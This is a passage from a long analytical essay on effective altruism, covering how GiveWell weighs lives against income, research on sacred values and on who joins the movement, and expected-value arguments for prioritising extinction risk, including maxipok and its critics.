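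These refusals are hard to turn into a weight, because a person who never switches sets no upper limit on the value of a life. Redfern and colleagues' central estimate was that saving one child was worth 91 transfers of $1,000. But the separate estimates were 14.5 for Kenya and 201 for Ghana, and each had a standard error larger than the estimate. IDinsight's other methods gave values between $38,000 and $115,000 per child, compared with about $14,000 under GiveWell's earlier weights. The values from IDinsight's research appear to be higher than GiveWell's, but how much higher is less clear.

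GiveWell combined the survey with its earlier work and raised the weight to 100 for any death averted. It later used a survey of about 70 large donors to vary the weight by age. It did not adopt everything the respondents seemed to want. For example, the statistical model gave a negative value to saving people over 40, which no charity could sensibly follow. If GiveWell had treated the refusals as infinite weights, it could never have funded a program that raised incomes while any life could still be saved.

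GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and says it grew out of ad hoc projects rather than a clear rationale. If GiveWell doubled the value it places on extra consumption, some programs that raise incomes would pass its funding bar, and it would probably fund fewer life-saving programs. However, the change from 48 to 100 shows that GiveWell will revise a moral judgment when it gets new evidence, even one that determines where much of its money goes.

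### How money against a life becomes lives against lives

Suppose a donor can spend $50,000 on an operation for one child or on bed nets that would save ten children at $5,000 each. If the donor chooses the nets, the first child's parents may feel that the donor put money ahead of their child's life, but an effective altruist would reply that the money went to saving ten other children. This description turns a taboo trade-off, between a life and money, into a tragic one, between some lives and others, which Tetlock found people more willing to accept.

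The new description is accurate only if the donor can't afford both, the $50,000 would save other lives if it weren't spent on the operation, somebody can estimate roughly how many, and each child's life matters equally. If so, choosing the operation means that nine more children die.

The claim about where the money would otherwise go doesn't always hold. If the donor would have spent the $50,000 on a car, the choice is between a child and a car. The argument works best for money already set aside for helping people, such as GiveWell's pooled funds. In one example from GiveWell, a donor gives $50 to a vitamin A program that GiveWell was going to fund anyway. This frees $50 of GiveWell's money for the next-best program, which might be malaria nets.

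Even inside such a budget, the argument doesn't remove every taboo, because GiveWell's comparison of a child's life with extra consumption for 134 people isn't a choice between lives. The extra money matters to very poor families, who can spend it on food and medicine. But many respondents in Ghana and Kenya knew what such money could do for their neighbors and still refused the trade.

Some humanitarian workers reject the choice between groups of people. Their agencies generally promise to be impartial, which means helping people according to need and starting with the most urgent cases. Sending money wherever it helps the most people can leave out those who are hardest to reach, who are often the worst off. This was part of the Oxfam chief executive's worry about South Sudan.

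Chappell points out that either choice leaves some children without a school, and also questions the focus on groups. Whether helping a few people from every group can feel like helping everyone depends on how someone draws the groups. The Bangladeshi children Oxfam could have educated but didn't are a group too. Chappell thinks individuals are what ultimately matter, and that it would be unfair to pass over a larger number of them because they come from the same place as children the charity has already helped.

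This reply is strong, but it relies on the assumption that a school place does as much good in Bangladesh as in South Sudan. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might count a place in South Sudan three times as much. In Chappell's example, the 100 places in South Sudan would then count as 300, still fewer than the 1,000 in Bangladesh. If they counted each place more than ten times as much, South Sudan would be the better choice. In both cases, they would still be comparing the two options.

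Promises are harder to include in the comparison. If an agency has told people in a war zone that it will stay, it may owe them something it doesn't owe strangers elsewhere. On one view Chappell describes, people should meet such special obligations first, as parents do with their children, and try to do the most good with what remains. He also thinks that a donor who supports an excellent cause that isn't the best one generally deserves no criticism. If effective altruists followed that advice, they might disagree with a colleague's choice of cause without the outrage that protects a sacred value.

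### What the numbers leave out

GiveWell's moral weights cover consumption, death and ill health, but they don't directly cover autonomy, relief from stigma or life satisfaction, which can matter a great deal to recipients. In the 2025 pilots, IDinsight asked people to choose between cash transfers and access to family planning for a young woman who was not yet pregnant. Nearly everyone said they would choose family planning no matter how much cash was offered. GiveWell has begun to estimate the value of contraception, which suggests that it sees the omission as something to fix rather than a reason to stop comparing programs.

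Crary argues in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that the problem is more basic than missing entries. She draws on what economists and political theorists call the institutional critique, which holds that effective altruists favor simple projects with quick, measurable results and neglect the political causes of suffering. One of her examples is Animal Charity Evaluators. Of the eight groups working on farmed animals that it rated highly in 2019, she counts six that mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and two that focused more on changing the system. The evaluator acknowledged being more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare improvements.

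Chappell answers this kind of criticism by arguing that effective altruists should support working for systemic change if the critic's evidence suggests it would do more good than the alternatives, and that otherwise the critic has no basis for calling it better. The record of past civil rights movements counts as evidence, so controlled trials aren't required. Chappell adds that effective altruists have been willing to estimate the value of preventing human extinction, so critics need to explain why nobody could estimate the harm of racism.

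I think the dilemma refutes the claim that effective altruism can't, in principle, support political change. We can learn less from it about what effective altruist organizations do in practice. A charity evaluator that knows how to measure cage sizes but not changes in public attitudes will tend to gather more evidence about cages. After some years, its evidence may favor work on cages partly because that is where it looked. Chappell says effective altruists should correct such a bias if it does harm, but they would first have to notice it.

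Crary's more radical claim is that talk of doing "the most good" is confused. She thinks people need a trained moral sensitivity to see what a situation calls for, and cannot work it out by standing back and adding up consequences. The right response is sometimes to improve people's lives and sometimes to give them what they are owed. Suppose a government has wrongly taken a family's land and could save several children with the money it owes the family. On Crary's view, if the government ought to pay the family, paying them does not produce a morally worse result that the government must justify.

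However, Crary accepts that when people are trying to improve others' lives, it makes sense to talk about better and worse outcomes. That seems to be enough to justify a donor comparing nets in Uganda with nets in the DRC. Her argument is stronger against ranking nets alongside work for justice, since the two may not be meant to produce the same thing. Effective altruists make both kinds of comparison, and they have a much better case for the first.

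### The price of a life and its worth

A person could accept all of GiveWell's arithmetic and still think that putting a price on people damages the relationship with them. Taillandier and colleagues note that critics have accused effective altruism of treating philanthropy as a rescue, with paternalistic effects. GiveWell concedes that turning death and suffering into units "can seem callous". Its main defense is that it doesn't have the money to prevent every preventable death.

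Another response is to ask recipients what they value. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* presents the surveys as a way to respect people's dignity and give them some influence over a funder's priorities. That is better than relying only on staff in rich countries. But the respondents do not control the money, and GiveWell decides how much their answers should count. Respondents who thought it wrong to compare lives with income at all were still asked to do so.

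Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, offers a different answer in the essay *The value of a life*. He imagines a village of people who don't age and would do almost anything to save one another. A dragon arrives and demands a yearly tax in gold from each villager. The tax rises with the villager's age, and the dragon eats anyone who can't pay. At first the villagers dig with their bare hands until they collapse, and the dragon eats ten of them in the first year and fifty in the second. In the third year they stop to rest and make tools, and they lose a hundred people, but in the fourth they lose two.

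Centuries later, the village has become a civilization that still tries to save as many people as it can. It makes films because they raise morale, which helps people produce more gold. Saving one more life now costs about as much as a thousand movie tickets, so Alice concludes that a life is worth a thousand viewings of a film. Bob protests that his mother's life is worth far more. Soares thinks Alice is right about how the villagers have to spend their money and Bob is right about what a life is worth. The price is low because of the dragon, and if the dragon went away, they would give up far more than a thousand films to save someone.

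GiveWell's funding bar works like the price in this story. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered the bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times because it expected to have more money. If a program at 16 times the benchmark prevents a death for $4,100, a similar program at 8 times would cost about $8,200 per death prevented, and one at 6 times about $11,000. GiveWell thus became willing to pay roughly a third more to save a life, without having to decide that children had become more valuable.

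Soares then imagines a button that has a one in a million chance of killing a random person. He says people should press it for $10 and give the money to charity. At $5,000 per life, $10 saves 0.002 lives on average, which is 2,000 times the expected loss from pressing. He also estimates that driving a car for a year carries about a one in ten thousand chance of killing somebody. That is the same risk as pressing the button a hundred times, and most drivers accept it for convenience.

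This example is less convincing than the village. Pressing the button risks killing someone who hasn't agreed to it, while a donor who chooses nets over an operation doesn't kill anyone. Many people think this difference matters, even when pressing has the better expected outcome. Chappell points out that effective altruists can accept moral limits on harming people and try to do the most good within them. A person can therefore use GiveWell's price to decide where to donate and still refuse to press the button.

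Soares's distinction answers part of the objection about relationships. The husband in the earlier example, who considered selling his marriage, caused offense by treating his wife as something he might give up for money. A donor who compares malaria programs isn't considering whether to sell anyone, and can regard every child as beyond price. The distinction also makes sacred values harder to detect, because a community that routinely calculates prices for lives may still hold life sacred.

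### Torture, dust specks and the neglect of numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, has argued that refusing to calculate is itself a moral mistake. In the blog post *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), he asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye that barely bothers them. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes. Yudkowsky would choose the torture, because he thinks a tiny harm to that many people adds up to something worse.

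In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky argued that sacred values often lead people into serious errors. For example, they can ignore how many lives are at stake, or feel unable to refuse any request for money made in the name of the sacred value. If AI safety became sacred, its supporters might be more tempted by the second error, since they would find it hard to say that a project cost too much.

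In a later post, Yudkowsky defended his answer with a series of small steps. Most people would rather have one person tortured for fifty years than a vast number tortured for fifty years minus a second. They would make the same kind of choice each time the torture got slightly shorter and the number of victims grew. After enough steps, the harm is no worse than a dust speck. Anyone who still prefers the specks has to reject one of the steps and say that a barely noticeable difference in severity outweighs any difference in the number of people.

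Critics reply that nobody with a speck in the eye has a complaint nearly as serious as the torture victim's, and adding more people doesn't make any one complaint stronger. On this view, someone can care how many people are harmed when the harms are similar, yet refuse to add up trivial harms to outweigh a terrible one. This position is reasonable, so preferring the specks is poor evidence that a person neglects numbers. A choice between one shooting and ten would be a better test.

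People can also neglect numbers when nothing sacred is involved. Redfern and colleagues asked respondents what they would pay for a medicine or vaccine that lowered their own risk of death. Those who first heard about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 offered $452 on average, while those who first heard about 10 in 1,000 offered $668, only about one and a half times as much for twice the benefit. But across everyone's answers to both questions, the average offer was $393 for the smaller reduction and $754 for the larger, nearly twice as much. Seeing the two options together seems to have made people more attentive to the numbers, which supports making comparisons openly.

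People can choose between two malaria programs without agreeing with Yudkowsky, since both options involve deaths. His question applies when GiveWell compares deaths with income. By its weights, doubling consumption for 200 people for a year does more good than saving a five-year-old. More than a third of the people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya wouldn't give up saving one child for 10,000 cash transfers. They may be right that no amount of extra income makes up for a child's death. But those transfers would cost $10 million, which could save 2,000 children at $5,000 per life, and the survey didn't offer that option.

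## Whether the culture changes people or attracts those who already compare

Many of the people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya refused to trade a child's life for extra income, but GiveWell's staff make such trades as part of their job. The staff may have learned to make them from effective altruism, or they may have taken the job because such trades never bothered them much. Similarly, the libertarian students Tetlock studied may have lacked outrage at taboo trades because of their politics, or they may have been drawn to libertarianism because such trades didn't outrage them.

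The answer matters for the hypothesis that a culture of comparison keeps AI safety from becoming sacred. If the culture teaches people to compare, it should influence all newcomers, including those who join because AI already frightens them. If it mostly attracts people who already like to compare, it does nothing for newcomers who don't, and any protection will weaken as the movement recruits more widely. People may also learn to compare but do so only when choosing charities. A member who has learned to rank malaria nets against deworming pills could still take offense when somebody asks how many malaria deaths would have to be prevented to justify a slightly higher risk of extinction.

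### Why most people resist ranking causes

Schubert and Caviola argue that most people treat giving as a matter of taste. They describe experiments by Jonathan Berman and colleagues, whose participants said they would use objective measures to choose an investment but follow their feelings when choosing a restaurant or a charity. In one experiment, participants learned that independent evaluators had rated arthritis research as the most effective, heart disease research second and cancer research third, but they preferred them in the opposite order. In another, most participants thought a donor should give to the charity that spoke to her heart, even though a different one would do more good.

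Participants held the president of a medical research center to a different standard, and most thought the president should put arthritis ahead of cancer. So people can rank causes, and they think someone responsible for the result should do so. Effective altruism asks private donors to see themselves as responsible in this way. Newcomers might accept that role fairly quickly, because it doesn't require them to reason any better than before.

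Some of the resistance remains even after an explanation, though. Schubert, Caviola and Jason Nemirow asked people how they would divide $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. On a scale from 1 (definitely split the money) to 7 (definitely give it all to the better charity), the average answer was 3.22. When the researchers explained that giving it all to the better charity would do more good, the average rose only to 4.83.

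Professional experience doesn't always remove the resistance either. Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer. One would reach half the population and save 1,100 lives, and the other would reach everyone and save 1,000. Most members of the public preferred the second test because it seemed fairer, and so did many experts in medical decision-making.

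Schubert and Caviola attribute part of this reluctance to sacred values. They think people avoid choosing between ways of saving lives because lives matter so much to them. If so, the effective altruists who care most about preventing extinction may also find it hardest to compare that goal with others, even if they are comfortable ranking charities.

### What people do with the figures

The public usually guesses that the best charities for the global poor are 1.5 to 2 times as effective as the average one, while experts put the difference at about 100 times. In an experiment by Schubert, Caviola and several colleagues, 56% of participants who had seen the experts' estimate gave all of a $100 donation to the more effective charity, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. In another of their experiments, participants could direct $1,000 to any charity in the world. None of the 167 people in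 the control group picked one that experts rate among the most effective, but 41% of the 207 who first read a short explanation and saw a link to GiveWell did.

Information has less effect when people have a favorite. Caviola and Joshua Greene asked 1,039 Americans to name the charity they cared about most and told them about a highly effective deworming program. When participants had to choose between the two, 18% chose deworming. Among others who were allowed to split the money evenly, 51% did. The studies differed in several ways, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But effective altruists who have spent years on AI safety are more like the people with a favorite charity than the people with $1,000 and no plans for it.

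Schubert and Caviola also tested whether people who accept a general principle apply it. Participants read that when helping others, "one should choose the option that saves more lives". Most agreed that this meant rescuing ten drowning children instead of one, and that it favored an effective malaria charity over a less effective HIV charity. They then made new choices without being reminded of the principle, including between arthritis research and cancer research, and between helping one identified victim and helping a larger number of anonymous ones. They were no more likely than other participants to choose the more effective option.

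This is the most direct evidence that the habit of comparison might stay within the cases where people learned it. But the lesson was very short, and effective altruists may practice for years. Schubert and Caviola describe a somewhat longer lesson, in which Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned more than 1,000 philosophy students at the University of California to spend a week studying the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. By the end of the semester, 43% of the meat group thought it was wrong to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the charity group. The share of the meat group's cafeteria purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the charity group's stayed at 52%. But the week on charity didn't turn students against luxury spending, and may even have made them more tolerant of it.

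So teaching can change what people do, at least on some subjects. Neither group studied how to compare causes, so we don't know whether that can be taught. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers were as sensitive as anyone else to the wording and order of moral dilemmas. That is discouraging, because whether people see a trade-off as taboo or tragic depends so much on its wording.

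### What members bring with them

To find out who is drawn to effective altruism, Schubert, Caviola and two colleagues wrote more than 100 statements about helping others and asked 534 Americans how far they agreed. The answers fell into two groups. "Expansive altruism" is a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including strangers, future people and animals. "Effectiveness-focus" is a willingness to do the most good even when that means passing over a cause one feels strongly about. The two were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.23), so many people who scored high on one did not score high on the other.

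| Sample | Expansive altruism (1 to 7) | Effectiveness-focus (1 to 7) | Scored at least 5 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public (534 people) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14.0% |
| New York University students (938) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 11.8% |
| Self-described effective altruists (226) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% |

Selection could produce this whole difference. If 14% of the public and 81% of effective altruists score at least 5 on both scales, high scorers would have to be about 26 times as likely as everyone else to join. That ratio is large but not absurd for a small movement with unusual ideas. A quarter of the New York University students agreed with the movement's main ideas after reading a brief introduction, although only 7.4% could show that they clearly understood what effective altruism was. Many of the students apparently already held compatible views.

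Differences between members and the public may not come only from who joins. In the US surveys, expansive altruism correlated more strongly with interest in learning more about effective altruism (0.47) than effectiveness-focus did (0.21). Yet members differ from the public more in effectiveness-focus (1.6 points higher) than in altruism (1.2 points higher), the opposite of what we would expect if curiosity alone decided who joined. Members may learn to care about effectiveness after they join, or those who don't care about it may leave. But effectiveness-focus was the better predictor of liking the introductory text (0.49 against 0.32), so the evidence is mixed. Members' scores may also be higher partly because the survey statements resemble the movement's principles and members know which answers their friends would approve of.

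*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 people from the general population. The effective altruists enjoyed effortful thinking more than the general population did. They also did better on word problems that have a tempting wrong answer, and such results are harder to fake than self-reports. These look more like traits people already had than habits they picked up from a charity movement, though members who read a lot about reasoning may have seen such problems before.

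The organ donors agreed less than the general population with statements about effectiveness. Yet over 16 choices between an effective charity and an ineffective one, both they and the effective altruists picked the effective one more often than the general population did. People can evidently choose well between charities without believing in effectiveness as a principle, so effective altruists' good choices aren't proof that their principles caused those choices.

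Openness to contrary evidence is the trait that matters most for changing one's mind about a cause, and the results on it conflict. Schubert and Caviola cite a study by Matti Wilks and colleagues in which members of Giving What We Can averaged 4.17 out of 5 on a scale of actively open-minded thinking, compared with 3.65 for the public. Law and colleagues found no significant difference between their three groups. The scale measures how people think evidence ought to be treated, so even a high score doesn't show that someone revises their own beliefs.

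### How others judge people who calculate

Members also have to put up with what other people think of them. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told Americans about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless a man pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants then read two people's opinions. One thought the man should push because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other thought killing is wrong even when the consequences are good. The 195 participants in the first experiment rated the second person more moral and more trustworthy, each by more than one standard deviation, which is a very large effect.

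In a second experiment, 219 people imagined sending a partner some of a 30-cent stake. The researchers would multiply whatever they sent, and the partner could return any amount. On average, participants sent 63% of the stake to the partner who opposed pushing and 40% to the partner who favored it. FORRT's replication catalog, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists one later attempt, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, which confirmed the main result. But *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* notes that most of this research uses a few similar dilemmas. The size of the penalty may depend on details such as whether the person acts or stands by.

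In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied choices closer to charity than pushing someone off a bridge to save others. Some of the 192 participants in their first study read about Susan, a grandmother who had won $2,000 and could give it to the Against Malaria Foundation or pay to fix her grandson's car. Others read about Janet, who could spend a weekend rebuilding flooded homes or cheering up her lonely mother. When the woman helped strangers, participants rated her loyalty at 4.64 out of 7, compared with 6.55 when she helped her family. They also thought she would make a worse friend and wife, but they considered her just as moral and thought she would make a better political leader.

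These women lost trust partly because they put strangers ahead of their families. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) examined calculation more directly by comparing donors who deliberate about cost-effectiveness with donors who empathize with the recipients. Across seven studies, participants saw the deliberators as less moral and less desirable as social partners. Participants also expected to be judged this way, and when the researchers drew attention to reputation, they became more likely to give to causes that aroused more empathy but were less cost-effective.

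Disapproval of this kind probably keeps some people out of effective altruism, so those who join may be people who mind it less. It could also draw members together. A group that outsiders consider cold has a reason to value coldness in its members, and might come to treat a willingness to calculate as a sign of loyalty. Members could then be calm about putting prices on lives and still be sensitive about anything that mattered to the group.

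The trolley experiments give little support to this idea. In the second one, participants who thought it was right to push didn't send significantly more money to the partner who agreed with them, and they expected the partner who disagreed to return more. But there were only about 60 of these participants, and they shared only an opinion about a trolley, while effective altruists share friends, employers and funders. The dispute over Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, is therefore a better place to look for group loyalty than a game between strangers.

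### When the method itself becomes sacred

If calculation became a badge of membership, it might also become sacred. In the blog post *Efficiency Is Sacred*, Hanson argues that treating efficiency as sacred would do less harm than treating most other things that way. He writes that people who revere medicine fail to evaluate treatments critically and get worse treatment as a result. He thinks economic efficiency is harder to distort. Economists compare the efficiency of two policies by asking how much people would pay in total to have one instead of the other, assuming they all have the same information and counting every effect they care about.

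Hanson argues that people tend to idealize sacred things by ignoring details, and that they refuse to trade sacred things for anything else. But efficiency, by definition, already includes every detail that matters to anyone and all the trade-offs. Suppose a town's residents would pay $3 million for a park and $2 million for a parking lot on the same land. Someone who reveres efficiency will insist on the park. A critic who says the town should also consider peace and quiet adds nothing, because residents already took that into account when they valued the park.

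People seem able to make sacrifices for efficiency. One reader disagreed, replying that people make sacrifices for sacred things and any sacrifice reduces efficiency, so efficiency can't be sacred. But a donor who gives up a favorite charity for a better one loses something that mattered to them, even though the total amount of good goes up. Effective altruists make this kind of sacrifice fairly often.

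A more serious problem is that nobody sees the full total. Economists and charity evaluators work with estimates, which leave things out, as GiveWell's moral weights do. Hanson's defense applies to the ideal measure, but people revere whatever figure they have. If he is right that reverence makes people overlook details, those who revere a figure would be especially likely to mistake it for the ideal measure.

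Economic efficiency measures benefits by what people can pay for them. If a tourist would pay $200 for a better hotel room and a poor family can raise only $50 for a child's medicine, the room counts for more. Effective altruists instead weigh benefits by how much they improve people's lives. That is a better standard for charity, but somebody has to choose the weights. An effective altruist who treated the resulting total as sacred would also be treating those choices as sacred.

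If members treat expected-value calculation as sacred, the effect on debates about AI is hard to predict. Supporters of AI safety work often defend it with such calculations, and members who revere them might take doubts about the inputs as hostility to reasoning. But if the estimates came to favor other causes, members who cared more about the method than about any one result would have to move their money. GiveWell did revise its moral weights, but it works in global health, where surveys and trials could show that it was wrong.

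### How to separate training from selection

None of these studies measured sacred-value responses among effective altruists. Schubert and Caviola, and Law and colleagues, asked them how much they would help others and how effectively. Neither team asked them to judge a person who had weighed a life against money, or the risk of extinction against deaths from malaria. Based on related evidence, it is therefore reasonable to guess either that effective altruism counteracts sacralization or that it doesn't.

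A study that could settle this question would have to begin before people join effective altruism. If several university groups had more applicants than places for an introductory course on it, researchers could randomly assign applicants to take the course now or to take an equally demanding course on another subject and wait a year. They could also recruit students who never applied. Everyone would begin by judging the hospital director from Tetlock's experiment. Less outrage among the applicants than among the other students at this stage would be evidence of selection. If outrage then fell more among those who took the course than among those still waiting, that would be evidence of training.

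To test whether the skill extends beyond charity, the researchers would add a case involving the movement's own priorities, in which a grantmaker considers moving $10 million from AI safety to malaria nets but decides against it. Half the participants would read that the decision took an afternoon, and the other half that it took six months. People who are used to comparing causes should think no worse of the grantmaker for taking six months, and might think better. If the course made students more tolerant of the hospital director but harsher toward the slow grantmaker, they would have learned to accept such comparisons except when they involved the cause their new friends cared about.

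The researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those who took the course and those who waited. They would need about 1,400 people in all to detect a difference of the same size in how harshly the two groups judged hesitation. They would also have to follow everyone for several years, including those who left. Otherwise, if people who were intolerant of comparison quit, the movement could appear to have made people more tolerant of it. Applicants who came because they feared AI would be especially informative, since they would arrive with a cause to protect and little practice in comparing it with others.

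## How the estimated value of the future outweighs other causes

GiveWell's estimate for malaria nets multiplies a long list of inputs. The usual argument for preventing extinction needs only two:

good done per dollar = reduction in the probability of extinction per dollar × value of the future

Suppose humanity survives with probability *p*, and its future is worth *V* if it survives and nothing if it goes extinct. The expected value of the future is then *p* × *V*, so a donation that raises *p* by *d* adds *d* × *V*. Because *d* is tiny for any one donation, the argument that the future outweighs other causes usually relies on an enormous *V*.

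### Bostrom's argument and the maxipok rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known versions of this argument. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with the loss caused by delay, since vast numbers of people might have lived in space during each year that humanity puts off settling it. But galaxies last for billions of years. If a billion years are at stake, raising the chance of reaching them by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who criticize this line of thought in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), cite Bostrom's advice that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

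In 2013, Bostrom put the argument in terms of lives, and the philosopher David Thorstad goes through the arithmetic in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

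Bostrom also considered a future with 10<sup>52</sup> lives, in which people spread through space and many of them exist as software. He gave this figure only a 1% chance of being right, but wrote that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024), Vasco Grilo points out that this answer is too small by a factor of ten billion. The gain is 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup> lives, which is 10<sup>21</sup> times a billion. Correcting the error doesn't change Bostrom's recommendation, whereas a far smaller error changed how GiveWell works.

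Bostrom condensed the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish between better and worse OK outcomes.

Later estimates have the same form. *The case for strong longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021), gives the example of spending $250 billion on health systems to prevent pandemics. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper, this would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million. With 10<sup>24</sup> expected future people, the spending would save around 200 million lives per $100, compared with 0.025 lives per $100 for the best charities focused on the near term.

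Grilo once accepted conclusions like these and now disputes them. To show where they lead, he collected estimates of how much each dollar should reduce extinction risk and took the median, 2.17 × 10<sup>-13</sup>. At that rate, $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. For the size of the future, he used a range from 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>54</sup> lives and gave each power of ten equal weight, for an average of 1.40 × 10<sup>52</sup>. Multiplying the two gives about 3 × 10<sup>39</sup> lives per dollar. A malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 saves 0.0002 lives per dollar, so preventing extinction appears to be about 10<sup>43</sup> times as cost-effective. The average depends almost entirely on the upper limit of the range. If Grilo had stopped at 10<sup>44</sup> lives, the result would have been roughly ten billion times smaller, but still far higher than the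 malaria charity's.

### Lexical priority and swamping

Suppose a donor must choose between a project that lowers the probability of extinction by *d* and a rival that saves *y* lives. A donor who gives survival lexical priority chooses the first project whenever *d* is greater than zero, however many lives the rival would save. A donor who calculates expected value chooses it only if *d* × *V* is greater than *y*, where *V* is the value of the future measured in lives, and so would switch to the rival if it saved enough lives.

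With Grilo's figures, however, no such rival exists. At $5,000 per life, $1 million spent on nets saves 200 people. A project with the same budget does more good if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 200 ÷ (1.40 × 10<sup>52</sup>), or about 1.4 × 10<sup>-50</sup>. No study could detect a reduction that small. Even saving all eight billion people now alive would do less good than a reduction of about 6 × 10<sup>-43</sup>. On these figures, the expected long-term benefits of work to prevent extinction easily exceed the expected short-term effects of any option, which is Thorstad's formal test for swamping in *The scope of longtermism*.

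The most direct way to tell the two donors apart is to ask how small *V* would have to be before they chose the nets. The donor who calculates would choose them if *V* were below *y* ÷ *d*, while the donor with a lexical priority wouldn't choose them at any finite *V*. On Grilo's figure for risk reduction, *y* ÷ *d* is about 900 million lives, which is fewer than the number of people alive today. If Grilo's figure is right, the case for extinction work doesn't depend on future generations.

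Lexical priority is close to what Tetlock and colleagues meant by a sacred value, since no finite amount of the ordinary good can outweigh the higher one. But a philosopher could defend a lexical ranking calmly and think no less of people who reject it. A community that relies on swamping can keep doing calculations whose result never changes. *More Everything Forever* makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that small changes in assumed probabilities lead longtermists to very different policies. Both complaints can be right, because probabilities matter a great deal when a donor compares two ways of protecting the future but hardly affect the choice between protecting the future and saving 200 people from malaria.

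### MacAskill's case against maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi test maxipok with an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it lowers the risk of extinction. But if *V* is the value of the future without the government, provided humanity survives, then the expected value is 0.99*V* without the government and 0.95*V* with it, so the government would do more harm than good.

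They separate an action's effect into two parts. One comes from changing the probability of survival and the other from changing how good survival is. If *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future when humanity does avoid it, the total effect is:

(*P*<sub>new</sub> − *P*<sub>old</sub>) × *K*<sub>old</sub> + *P*<sub>new</sub> × (*K*<sub>new</sub> − *K*<sub>old</sub>)

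For the world government, this comes to 0.01*V* − 0.05*V*, a loss of 4% of the future's value. *V* is a factor in both terms, so the loss is 4% whether the future holds a trillion lives or 10<sup>52</sup>. Swamping happens only when one option affects the distant future and the other doesn't. The example is therefore a good test for lexical priority, since someone who accepts the world government for the one-percentage-point gain isn't maximizing expected value.

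Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because actions could then do little except move the world from one group to the other. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three reasons to believe it. The first is that any decent civilization might eventually discover what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. The second is that value might have a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would come near, but this idea also has problems, which the questions about bad futures below explain. The third is that the best use of matter and energy might be so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it count. They are undecided about the third reason but think different groups may end up controlling different parts of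 space. If one group uses a third of space well and the others waste theirs, the future will be about a third as good as it could be.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that some choices short of catastrophe could last indefinitely. AI systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check that their goals haven't changed, so they could enforce a constitution for as long as civilization exists. MacAskill and Assadi think some permanent settlement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. They recommend working on any issue that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as the legal rights of digital minds or the division of resources in space.

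Maxipok's defenders can reply that a rule of thumb only has to lead to good choices more often than the alternatives do, so one odd case doesn't refute it. They can add that rival governments would find it easier to agree on a goal as simple as avoiding catastrophe than on a plan for the best future. And many permanent settlements might be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes, in which case maxipok already covers them. These replies make the rule look useful, but defenders who rely on them concede that it isn't lexical, meaning that it doesn't give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over other goals.

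MacAskill helped found effective altruism, so his criticism of its best-known rule about existential risk is some evidence that members can question the priority. But he and Assadi want to widen the set of long-term goals, and their argument gives no reason to move money from AI safety to malaria nets.

### Whether avoiding extinction now secures the distant future

The formula assumes that preventing extinction gains the average value of all the futures that might follow. Grilo thinks it would mostly lead to worlds only slightly better than extinction. In the most extreme case, the last human would die in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to finding a pen missing from a desk after ten minutes away. At the speed of light, the pen could have traveled 180 million kilometers, but it is far more likely to be somewhere in the house.

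To illustrate how quickly the gain might shrink, he supposes that it falls exponentially as the value *v* of a future rises, in proportion to *v* × *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>. For a future of 1.40 × 10<sup>52</sup> lives, this is roughly 10 to the power of −6 × 10<sup>51</sup>, which is effectively zero.

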